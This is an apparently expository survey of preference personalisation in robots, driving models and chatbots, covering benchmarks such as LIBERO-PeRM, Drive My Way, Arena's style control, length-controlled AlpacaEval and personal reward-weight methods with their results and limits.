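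Before each task, participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted, then answered 100 questions. They then examined four unlabelled versions of the feature, trained on 0, 25, 50 or 100 of their answers, and rated how well each captured their preference. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average ratings were 12.3, 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7. All three trained versions did significantly better than the untrained one, and 50 answers did significantly better than 25, but the last 50 added almost nothing. The researchers expected 100 questions to take 8 to 10 minutes, so about five minutes of answers would be enough for one feature.

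This study is a useful exception because the participants had their own preferences, whereas most of the others assigned them. But the experimenters still told people what to think about, so nobody had to notice unprompted that sharpness might matter. The ratings also show only that people approved of what the robot had learned, not that it could predict their later choices.

In the written descriptions for the utensils, six of the 12 people shared a general preference for sharper ones to stay further away. The other six held five variants of it. Two of them agreed that a spoon and a spatula are equally harmless. Of the other four, one didn't mind where the spoon and spatula were but wanted the fork and knife beyond a certain distance, and didn't mind how far beyond it they were. Another wanted every utensil kept out of a zone around the person, with a larger zone for sharper ones.

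For the stove, seven people generally wanted the hand to stay further away as the heat rose. The other five each described a different rule. One wanted the robot to stay at least half the countertop's width away whenever the stove was on at all. Another described a fixed circle around the stove and didn't mention its heat, which suggests that heat is a nuisance variable for that person. A third wanted more distance from a hotter stove unless the robot was holding a spatula, so that rule also depended on a factor from the other task.

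One reviewer sorted these descriptions into groups, and people who wrote only in general terms ended up together. "Further away when sharper" could mean ten centimetres to one person and a metre to another, so the groups of six and seven may hide more disagreement. The grouping may also overstate disagreement, since some descriptions may differ only in how much detail people wrote.

Distance from a person or a hot stove mattered to everyone in the study, so a correct mask for each of the 12 participants would have had a 1 for it. Those masks would still have missed most of what distinguished the participants from one another. The researchers suggest that a robot could start from a widely shared rule and then personalise it. That would suit the half of the group who wanted roughly the same thing, and the robot could save its questions for people like the one with the spatula.

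## Colour, placement and route preferences in current robot models

Hwang and colleagues built their reward model for one robot arm and one kind of task. Many newer robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a text instruction directly into movements for a wide range of tasks. With such a robot, Omar could just add a sentence about his blue mug to the instruction. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested current models with such sentences in *LIBERO-PeRM* and found that, without special training, the models mostly act as if the sentences weren't there.

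### The same task with and without a preference

LIBERO-PeRM extends LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks such as putting a mug on a plate. The robot's text has two parts, one for the task and one for the preference. A preference changes how the robot reaches the goal but not the goal itself. There are 37 single preferences:

- eight about motion, such as keeping away from one area of the table, or moving slowly
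- 14 about skill, such as turning a mug as it goes down so that the handle points outward, or pushing an object instead of lifting it
- 15 user profiles, such as preferring red objects, or keeping food in the upper drawer (the sort of rule that TidyBot infers from examples of tidying)

Each task in the benchmark combines an instruction, a layout, a goal and one preference condition, which can be "no preference". The benchmark has 312 tasks, with more than 100 demonstrations each on average. Software generates the demonstrations from a library of recorded skills.

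For motion and skill preferences, the scene and task wording are the same with or without a preference. For a profile such as "prefers red objects", the software adds a red object of the same kind as the original and rewords the task to fit either one. Colour is then nuisance when the text states no preference and signal when it does, in the same scene and for the same task. Ruth and Omar differ in the same way, but here the robot can tell from a sentence which of them is asking.

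However, the preferences are assigned. Li and colleagues kept only those that software could measure and that fitted LIBERO's existing scenes. Fifteen people rated how plausible they were in a real household, giving an average of 8.35 out of 10. The profiles scored lowest, at 7.73. Adding a preference that applies to roughly five tasks takes about 20 minutes of manual work, so the list can grow, but a researcher still has to think of each entry.

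### Two scores

The success rate is the share of runs in which the robot completes the task. For the satisfaction score, each run also gets a label d of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it met the preference. With N runs, satisfaction is

SA = (1/N) Σ gₙ dₙ

where gₙ is 1 if the robot completed the task in run n and 0 if it didn't. A run that respects the preference but fails the task therefore earns nothing.

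Here are four invented runs for "put the mug on the table" with the preference "keep away from the stove":

| What the robot does | Task completed | Label | Adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the mug and stays well clear of the stove | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Delivers the mug but comes close to the stove | yes | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Delivers the mug straight across the stove | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Stays well clear but drops the mug | no | 1 | 0 |

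Success is 3/4, or 75%. Satisfaction is 1.25/4, or 31%. Dividing satisfaction by success gives 0.42, the average label among completed runs. This measures how well the robot follows preferences separately from how often it drops things.

### What models do without special training

Li and colleagues first tested six models that had no training on preferences. π0.5, the model that MolmoBot outperformed on real pick-and-place tasks, did best overall:

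| Preference in the text | Success | Satisfaction | Average label in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | not scored | not scored |
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 0.25 |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 0.25 |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 1.00 |

In the motion and skill rows, the robot does the task but disregards how the user wants it done. Its 25% satisfaction at full success could mean that it followed one preference in four, or that every run earned the lowest label above zero. It is impossible to tell which from the averages alone, but the second seems more likely because two weaker models have the same 0.25 ratio of satisfaction to success, π0-fast on skill (18.27% satisfaction at 73.08% success) and SmolVLA on motion (4.17% at 16.67%).

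A run might earn 1/4 without any influence from the preference, for example if the user asks for a slow movement and the robot's normal speed is moderate. Scoring the same labels on runs without the preference sentence would show how much the sentence adds, but Li and colleagues report only success for those runs. Completed runs don't always earn 1/4, though, since OpenVLA-OFT's averaged 0.05 on skill.

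With user profiles, by contrast, the two scores are identical for all six models, so a robot that picks the wrong object evidently fails the task too. The preference may not explain all of the fall from 97.6% to 19.1%, because the runs without a preference used LIBERO's original instructions, while the profile tasks used the reworded, more general ones. A model that had learned the original wording could do worse with the new one.

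### Training on preferences

Fine-tuning helps a lot. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations of the preferences using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. In familiar layouts, preference satisfaction across all three types reached 82.5%.

In new layouts, with the same tasks and preferences, the figure was 28.4%. Most of the drop came from failed tasks, as success fell from 85.0% to 37.5%. Among completed runs, the average label fell only from 0.97 to 0.76. Profiles did worst, with an average label of 0.61 in new layouts, compared with 0.94 for skill. A robot that has learned to pick red objects in one kitchen can't be relied on to do so in another.

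A home robot also has to keep doing ordinary tasks for people who have stated no preference. Li and colleagues compared two ways of combining ordinary LIBERO demonstrations with preference demonstrations, either mixing them or training on the ordinary ones first:

| Training | Success without a preference | Satisfaction, all preferences | Satisfaction, motion | Satisfaction, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
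| Preferences only | not reported | 82.5% | 85.4% | 42.6% |
| Mixed | 91.0% | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| Ordinary first, then preferences | 52.3% | 74.7% | 67.4% | 68.3% |

After training in sequence, the robot lost the ability to do almost half of its ordinary tasks. This is worrying for personalisation, because the natural order is to train a robot in the factory and adapt it to its owner later. If Omar's preferences overwrite part of what the robot learned in the factory, it becomes less useful to Ruth as well. Mixing avoids most of this loss, but it requires keeping the factory data and reusing it for each adaptation.

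The last column comes from prompts that hint at a preference without stating it. For example, the text might mention that a mug just out of the microwave is too hot to touch, so the robot should pick it up by the handle. Both recipes that included ordinary data handled hints much better than training on preferences alone, but did worse on motion. The ordinary demonstrations may have made the robot return to its usual speed and path, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. They trained one model per recipe and repeated only the evaluation, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

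### Why demonstrations without a preference help

Li and colleagues got better performance from about 2,250 training demonstrations when they spread them over five layouts instead of two. With the number of layouts fixed at three, performance also improved when they included matched demonstrations of the robot working in the same layouts with no preference.

Suppose every demonstration in one kitchen has the preference "keep away from the stove", and the arm always swings 20 cm to the side. The policy can fit these demonstrations perfectly by learning to make that detour in this kitchen, without using the preference text. If half of the demonstrations instead have no preference and the arm goes straight, the best a policy that uses only the scene can do is a 10 cm detour every time, with an average squared error of 100 cm². A policy that also uses the text can reduce the error to zero, so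 training pushes the policy to use it.

Kim and colleagues' robot learned to use the colour word in the same way, from repainted cubes. A personalised robot therefore needs examples both from people who care about a factor and from people who don't, and its input must include something that distinguishes the two groups.

### Preferences that combine or conflict

People have more than one preference at a time. Li and colleagues trained a policy on each preference in a pair separately, then requested both at once. Preference satisfaction was 58.3% on the individual preferences and 25.0% on the combination. Separating combined preferences was harder. A policy trained on A and B together, and on A alone, had 0% satisfaction when given text requesting only B, although it completed the task in 37.5% of runs.

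Training on every combination isn't practical. The 37 preferences make 666 possible pairs, some of them contradictory, and the benchmark covers 18 combinations.

When two preferences conflicted, such as speeding up and slowing down, neither clearly prevailed. Satisfaction fell from 63.4% to 47.8%, even though the scoring counted whichever of the two the robot met better.

When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot followed the task in 33.3% of runs, the preference in 29.2%, and neither in 37.5%. These percentages could come from as few as 24 runs, split 8, 7 and 9, so the gap between the first two may be a single run. The large share of runs that achieved neither is more informative. A person would probably ask what the user meant, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices a conflict or asks about it.

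### Is this an invariance?

π0.5's scores look like an invariance to the preference sentence, and in effect the robot treats everyone as if they were Ruth. But the scores don't show where the problem lies. The image encoder might have dropped the colour or position that the preference depends on. The model might register the sentence but give it almost no influence over the movement. Or it might never have learned the movement at all, which is plausible for preferences such as throwing an object instead of placing it.

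A modest amount of fine-tuning got the robot to act on most preferences in familiar layouts, so a permanent loss is unlikely. This result doesn't identify the original cause, because the added weights could have repaired any of these faults.

Outside evidence supports the second explanation. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision Overrides Language* that models trained on LIBERO often work out the task from the scene alone. With no instruction, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1%. When given a new instruction in a familiar scene, π0.5 did the old task in 60.9% of runs and the new one in 13.2%. In one set of tests, removing the object that the old task involved raised three models' average success on new instructions from 20% to 40%.

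Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded only 10.2% of the time in the one group of LIBERO tasks where the scene stays the same and only the goal changes. The model had to rely on the instruction because its training scenes didn't show which goal was intended. This is consistent with the benefit of matched demonstrations.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares this kind of shortcut to the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. People read the word first because they have more practice at reading than at naming colours, and these robots similarly rely on the scene because it is the cue they have practised most.

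Fang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no new demonstrations. The software computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω sets the strength. If the arm would move 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 6 cm with it, an ω of 2 moves it 10 + 2 × (6 − 10) = 2 cm to the left. This method raised π0.5's success rate on new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%, and to 21.7% when a separate model computed a₀.

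The method can only amplify an influence that already exists. If a₁ and a₀ are identical, their difference is zero and no value of ω helps. The same subtraction would make a good test for LIBERO-PeRM, because running a model on the same scene with and without the preference sentence would show directly whether the sentence changes the model's movements.

### A vector for each driver

A model can also receive a preference as numbers. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) represents each driver by a *user vector*, a learned list of numbers that goes into the driving model along with the camera image and the route. Some chatbot reward models also keep a set of weights for each user. Training determines what the numbers encode, so nobody has to list the factors that drivers care about.

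The data come from 30 people who filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. They then drove 20 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. The routes included overtaking, merging into traffic, and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

The training has two main stages:

1. One network turns a driver's questionnaire into a vector, and another turns a stretch of recorded driving into a vector. Both train with a contrastive loss like the one for image models, in which a driver's questionnaire and driving count as a matching pair.
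2. The questionnaire network is then frozen, and its vector goes into a driving model that already knows how to drive. The model learns small adjustments to speed and steering, and it earns more reward the closer its actions are to what that driver did.

The first stage keeps whatever helps tell drivers apart. If everyone in the study slowed down for cyclists, that habit wouldn't help match a questionnaire to a driver, so nothing in this stage would train the vector to encode it. The driving model can still learn such shared habits from its other training.

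In the second stage, the model also trains with the vector of the least similar driver. The recorded action is rescaled by the ratio of the two drivers' averages, so that the model learns to act differently in the same situation. Suppose a driver averages 0.4 on the accelerator, the other driver averages 0.6, and the recorded action is 0.5. The other driver's target should be 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75. The paper inverts the ratio, which is probably a misprint, since it would give 0.33 and make the car accelerate less when imitating the driver who accelerates more.

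### How well the car matches its driver

Wang and colleagues used 25 drivers for this training and held back five. To score the result, they grouped the drivers by their recorded driving and checked how often the car's driving fell into the right driver's group. Ten evaluators also rated from 1 to 10 how closely the car's driving resembled each driver's. The comparison method, MORL-PD, gives a driving model explicit weights for speed and comfort.

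| Driver | Right group, Drive My Way | Right group, MORL-PD | Rating, Drive My Way | Rating, MORL-PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 0.92 | 0.42 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| 2 (in training) | 0.92 | 0.58 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 3 (held back) | 0.83 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 (held back) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

Each driver had 12 test routes, so 0.92 means 11 out of 12. With driver 1's vector, the car averaged 8.5 metres per second and kept 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead, while with driver 2's it averaged 5.6 metres per second and kept 50 metres behind.

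Matching a person's group is a weaker result than matching the person. If a group contains all the fast drivers, a car that drives fast in a generic way gets a perfect score. The evaluators' ratings partly make up for this, but they too measure resemblance. Someone who drives aggressively may want a calmer ride as a passenger, and copying their driving would not reveal that preference.

The results for drivers 3 and 4 are impressive because the car had only their questionnaires. But two people who give the same answers get the same vector, however differently they drive. If Ruth and Omar are the same age and both drive to work, the car may treat them alike. With only 25 drivers in training, the model could also learn coincidences, such as a link between a long commute and late braking that happened to hold for three people.

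Passengers can adjust the style for a single trip with remarks like "I'm late for work". GPT-5 turned each instruction into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, along with limits such as a preferred speed, and experts reviewed these before training. Aggressive instructions raised the efficiency score by 18.8% compared with conservative ones, against 3.7% for the model this one builds on. They also lowered the overall driving score by 3.9%. In emergency braking with driver 1's vector, an aggressive instruction cut the score from 95 to 84, so a real car would need firm limits on how far a passenger's instructions can affect its safety margins. All of these tests took place in the simulator.

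### What a user can inspect and correct

A written preference is easy to check. Omar can read "prefers blue objects" and change it to "blue or green" if that is what he means. But the sentence only records what he asked for. An untrained π0.5 could keep bringing him red mugs even when the sentence is correct, and rewording it might make no difference.

A user vector has the opposite problem. It clearly affects the driving, but nobody can tell what its numbers mean. If the car follows other vehicles too closely, the driver can't look up which number is responsible. Changing a questionnaire answer produces a new vector, which might alter speed and lane changes too. Asking the car to be careful works for the trip, but the request doesn't update the vector, so the driver would have to ask again on the next trip.

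Users can correct numbers without knowing what they mean if they see the effects immediately. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) learns a small space of styles from demonstrations and lets people choose a point in it with a slider or a click. In a driving simulation, the space was a square that covered speed and distance from other cars. After ten minutes of practice, ten people needed an average of 2.1 clicks to reach an assigned style, compared with 3.9 answers when they chose between pairs of movements. Nine of the ten preferred clicking. An earlier group without practice showed no significant difference.

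Participants complained that the axes had no labels. The system couldn't supply any because it had learned only which demonstrations were similar, not what they had in common. One axis can mix two factors, so that a click meant to increase the distance also changes the speed. Someone must also demonstrate every combination of style extremes, which means four for two dimensions and eight for three.

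In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) combined words with numbers. They trained a robot whose style is set by a single number, scaled so that equal steps produce roughly equal changes in behaviour. Only the two extremes need a description, such as "gentle" and "firm". A language model then picks the number. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the robot is at 0.5, "slightly firmer" moves it to between 0.6 and 0.7. When the researchers repeatedly asked a robot to fold a T-shirt a bit more loosely, the folds kept getting looser, while those of a model that took the words directly soon stopped changing. FLEX ignores corrections of this kind.

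A user could also see the number, remember it and change it back. But Robledo and colleagues tested one preference at a time, using requests written by a language model instead of real users. Such a scale also exists only for a factor that varied in the demonstrations. If none of them involved a rug, Ines has no number to adjust, and her best option is still to tell the robot what she wants in a sentence, provided it has learned to act on it.

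## Length and style preferences in chatbot answers

A chatbot can usually follow a request such as "keep it short". Without one, the length and tone of its answers depend on the preferences it learned in training. People and AI judges tend to choose the longer of two answers. Designers often treat this as a distortion and correct for it, which amounts to deciding for everybody that length shouldn't count.

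Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines each ask a chatbot how a heat pump works. Omar wants three sentences, Ines wants a full explanation with headings, and Ruth is happy with either. The answer's length is therefore signal for Omar and Ines but nuisance for Ruth.

### Correcting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena, is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. In August 2024 they added a correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

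P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), and β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Without the last term, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The list z contains four differences in style between the answers: their length in tokens (word fragments), and their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The list γ has one coefficient for each. A single regression fits β and γ together, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β alone.

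The software computes each difference as (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value), then rescales it. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each difference a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins σ(0.249), or 56%, of the votes. After controlling for these features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th on the leaderboard and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

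The correction can also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. The regression could then attribute some of the reasoning's benefit to length, which would lower the score of a model that reasons carefully.

Arena still uses the approach, with changes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds to the list of style features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary formula in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*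 describes a competing leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

### Correcting an AI judge for length

AlpacaEval, an automatic test, uses an AI judge in place of voters. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a formula much like Arena's to these verdicts:

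P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

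They tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. This moved the baseline model's own win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. They also added a small penalty on φ to prevent gaming. Without the penalty, a developer could cut short the answers a model did badly on, and the regression would attribute the losses to length and discount them. With it, the regression attributes such losses to the model first.

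The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its human votes still reflected any preference voters had for length. The AI judge, which was meant to stand in for these voters, therefore seems to have overvalued length even by their standards.

### Misled raters and divided raters

People might want to remove the effect of length from human ratings for two different reasons. One is that length misleads raters, who may choose a long answer because it looks thorough, without noticing that it gets the facts wrong. Correcting for this helps every user, since nobody wants a wrong answer.

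The other reason is that people disagree about length. Omar and Ines both understand what they are reading but want answers of different lengths. Removing length from the reward would give them the same medium-length answer, which suits neither. Disagreement justifies recording what each person wants, but only the first reason justifies removing length from the reward for everyone.

Arena's length coefficient, γ, is the same for every voter, so it can't distinguish a slight preference shared by all voters from opposing preferences that partly cancel out. Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 56% of the votes. Every voter might lean slightly towards length. Or 63% of voters might have a coefficient of 1 and choose the longer answer 73% of the time, while the other 37% have a coefficient of −1 and choose it 27% of the time. The longer answer would still win 56% of the votes, since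 0.63 × 0.73 + 0.37 × 0.27 ≈ 0.56.

Repeated votes from the same people would separate these cases. A researcher could also test whether raters are misled by showing them the errors in each answer and letting them vote again. Raters who then switch to the short answer were misled by length, while those who wanted the short answer all along have a preference.

The distinction matters less for a leaderboard, because a reader may reasonably want to know which model is best on content and choose a style later. LMSYS offers the ranking both with and without the correction. The correction does harm when a designer builds it into the reward that trains a chatbot, because Omar and Ines then have to accept its effect on the answers they get.

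Many papers discuss personalised chatbots, but few test what real readers want. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports one such test. Each of 28 volunteers saw 30 questions with two answers each and chose between the answers. The system learned a volunteer's tastes from the first 15 choices. For the other 15 questions, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version rewritten for that volunteer. The volunteers chose the rewritten version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

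The preferences came from a model trained on 84 kinds of simulated user, each with two traits, such as liking concise or formal answers. Readers seem to want a style that GPT-4o doesn't provide by default. But the study didn't offer anyone an answer rewritten for a different volunteer. If most of the 28 volunteers wanted the same change, such as shorter answers, a single new default could have done as well.

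### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each user a reward of their own without training a separate model for each. The reward of user h for answer y to question x is

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

where φ is a list of features that all users share and w_h is the user's own list of weights. As with the robots that learned a shared representation from similarity queries, the system learns φ once and then freezes it. The training data must record which rater made each choice, though an anonymous number is enough. For a new user, the system fits only w_h, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

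Suppose one feature measures detail, and two answers score 0.9 and 0.2 on it. Ines has a weight of 2, so her rewards for the two answers differ by 1.4, and the model predicts that she will choose the detailed one 80% of the time. The prediction is 20% for Omar, whose weight is −2, and 50% for Ruth, whose weight is 0. In practice the features have no labels, and users don't need to explain their preferences to the system.

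A short inequality shows how much there is to gain. Let z(h) be the probability that user h prefers the first of two answers. A system that must choose one answer for everybody can please people at best

max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

of the time, where E is the average over users. A system that knows who is asking can choose separately for each person, which gives

E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

Suppose half the raters choose the first answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Giving everyone the same answer would please people 50% of the time on average, while choosing an answer for each person would please them 90% of the time.

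When everyone leans the same way, the two sides of the inequality are equal and personalisation gains nothing. If half the raters chose the first answer 90% of the time and half chose it 60% of the time, both sides would be 0.75. The inequality assumes that the system knows each person's z. A system that has to estimate z from a few noisy choices can do worse than one that ignores individuals.

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how best to collect the training data. With m raters who each give n answers, the gap between a model's error in training and its error on new people shrinks roughly in proportion to

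√( (V_within / n + V_between) / m )

V_within is how much the error varies between answers from the same rater, and V_between is how much the average error varies between raters. Collecting more answers per rater reduces only the contribution of V_within. If V_within is 0.20 and V_between is 0.05, a hundred answers from each of ten raters give a standard error of 0.072, while one answer from each of a thousand raters gives 0.016. A designer who wants to learn which features matter to people like Omar therefore needs many raters, although the designer can learn very little about any one rater's weights from a single answer.

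### How many answers a new user has to give

Barreto and colleagues invented users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. This gives 2¹³, or 8,192, possible users. They trained a model on about 61,000 pairs of chatbot answers and tested it on 500 users who were not in the training data.

The model predicted about 70% of each new user's other choices from ten of their answers. It adapted well with 30 answers and improved only slightly with 50. When the model had at least 32 features, its accuracy hardly fell as users' tastes diverged, whereas an ordinary reward model became much less accurate.

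Two of the comparisons are more revealing than the headline figure. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance at predicting the rest. Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights on top of an ordinary reward model, which had been trained without knowing who made each choice, and it did no better than without them. The model's features seem to have lost what distinguishes one user from another, much as a colour-blind representation loses what distinguishes Omar's mug.

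Choosing questions carefully can further reduce the number needed. Shenfeld and colleagues' system, which uses the same kind of personal weights, always presents the pair of answers for which the predicted preference is least certain. In simulations, 15 such questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

These users were all simulated, and they never contradicted themselves. To get closer to real people, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models as the users, because each had been trained on human ratings. With 50 answers from the new "user", their method matched or beat the ordinary model in most tests. But they had removed the pairs on which almost all the reward models agreed, and each reward model represents the average of many people.

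### Features with names

Unlabelled features are hard for users to check or correct, as with the driving vectors. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, keep the personal weights but give every feature a name. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible answers, and names 20 ways in which the answers differ, such as how playful they are.
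2. A small language model scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. If it gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 3, the system records 3.6.
3. The user picks a favourite answer to each question.
4. The system fits one weight per feature to these choices, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two options.
5. The chatbot trains on its own new answers, with the weighted scores as the reward.

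One of their datasets, ELIP, covers the tastes of Omar and Ines. It has 100 everyday questions with four answers each. Its eight simulated users cover every combination of three preferences: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal.

After 50 questions, Thonet and colleagues' system predicted a user's favourite among four answers 75.3% of the time. A conventional reward model, made by retraining a whole language model for each user, reached 72.0%. It had matched 99.6% of its training examples, so had largely memorised them. Thonet and colleagues could fit their system's weights for all eight users in about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 50 minutes on a specialised chip for the conventional models. Their system stayed about as accurate with as few as 16 questions.

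Across ELIP and a second dataset about role-playing characters, an AI judge preferred the answers the chatbot then wrote to untailored ones 77.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a standard method that trains the chatbot directly on the user's choices. On ELIP alone, the standard method did better, at 75.8% against 73.8%. The names also let users adjust the system. Omar could see that it has given "level of detail" a negative weight, and change the weight or switch it off. However, the names come from the questionnaire, so GPT-4o is unlikely to name a quality that is the same in all the answers there.

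### Separating what people share from what they don't

With simulated users, personal weights work well. A test on real ratings from November 2026 was much less encouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* splits the reward so that the value of the personal part is measurable:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is a long list of numbers that a fixed reward model computes from the question and answer, and V picks out a few directions in it. The weights w̄ are common to all users, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. If deleting every δ_u makes the predictions worse, these deviations were useful.

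Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, the researchers behind the method, applied it to two collections of real ratings. PRISM has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment has about 15,000 from five countries. From the second they took 200 English-speaking users, who had typically made 225 choices each. They also built artificial tests in which they knew that users disagreed:

| Data | One direction for everyone | A direction for each user |
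|---|---|---|
| Invented users with planted tastes | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with a planted taste | 57% | 88% |
| Community Alignment, real choices | 67% | 67% |

On the real choices, deleting the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same for users with more than 250 choices. For 60 new users, personal weights fitted to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the shared direction, and fitting them to more choices only brought accuracy back to the shared direction's level. The shared part predicted choices about three points better than the original reward model, even for people whose choices were not used to fit it.

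They also found an error behind some earlier, stronger results. The public code for LoRe, a similar method, had stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected one as a programming list with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. When both answers were in the same format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

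Real people may still differ. The numbers in e(x, y) come from a reward model trained on pooled ratings, and Barreto and colleagues found that such features can lose information that distinguishes users. The planted tastes don't rule out this loss, because the researchers defined them using those same numbers. But loss is unlikely to explain the formatting result, because the numbers represent formatting clearly.

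Tastes may vary more with the situation than with the person. Ines may want a full explanation of a heat pump but a one-line answer when she is looking for a train. A single set of weights would average over both situations. Arena's different results for search suggest that the situation has some effect.

Length had little influence on people's choices in Community Alignment. Always picking the answer with more words would have predicted 50.8% of choices, so correcting for length would have removed almost nothing. The size of length's effect, whether or not it is a distortion, depends on who is rating and which answers they see.

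### What personalisation can damage

Some qualities of an answer should stay the same whatever a user wants. An answer about medicine has to be accurate for both Omar and Ines. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of learning personal preferences and checked whether they affected such qualities.

The three datasets differ widely in how much their users disagree. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style, and they disagree on every pair of answers. In Personal-LLM, eight reward models stand in for users, and one of them matches the majority's choice only 33% of the time. In TL;DR, five real people chose between summaries of online posts. At least one of the five disagreed on 49% of the pairs, but each person agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time.

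The methods differed most where people disagreed, by up to 36%. On TL;DR, nearly all of them did about equally well. The best method on average combined a shared model with a learned description of each user. It beat a separate model for each user by up to 6%, but the separate models served the unusual user in Personal-LLM better. Sharing evidence across users reduces the data needed, but as with pooled similarity answers, the people it disadvantages include those who differ most from the group.

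To test for side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and fine-tuned it on one user's preferences at a time. Its judgement stayed about the same after training on TL;DR. After training on the other two datasets, it predicted the user better but did worse on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with declines of up to 20% in safety and reasoning. The researchers call this the "personalization tax".

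The P-SOUPS result is more worrying because those users had preferences about expertise, detail and style, and none had asked for unsafe answers. The fine-tuning changed the whole model, so learning a style preference could overwrite what the model had learned about safety. The robot that lost almost half of its ordinary tasks after training on preferences had a similar problem. However, the P-SOUPS experiment measured how well reward models judge answers, and didn't test the answers of a chatbot trained with them. It also doesn't show that every kind of personalisation does the same damage. A method that freezes the shared features and fits only a few weights can overwrite much less of the earlier training.

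### Personalising within limits

In response to such findings, Gârbacea rejects both a single standard for everybody and no standard at all. She would decide what to personalise by asking who bears the consequences. Tone, length, format and level of expertise mainly affect the reader, so the system should adapt them freely. Accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm others must stay the same for everyone. She places value-laden topics and vulnerable users between these two groups, and would allow personalisation there only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them.

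She also argues that a single standard has its own risks. People whom a pooled model serves badly may not complain, because they have never seen a better alternative. She cites a study in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after people had used language models extensively. In her view, refusing to personalise shapes people too, by pushing them all towards the same norm.

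This is a good answer to the objection that personalisation abandons shared standards, but a weaker one to Dong and colleagues. Their users stayed almost entirely within the factors she would let a system adapt, yet their reward models still got worse at judging safety. Her limits need a mechanism that prevents personal training from changing the fixed factors.

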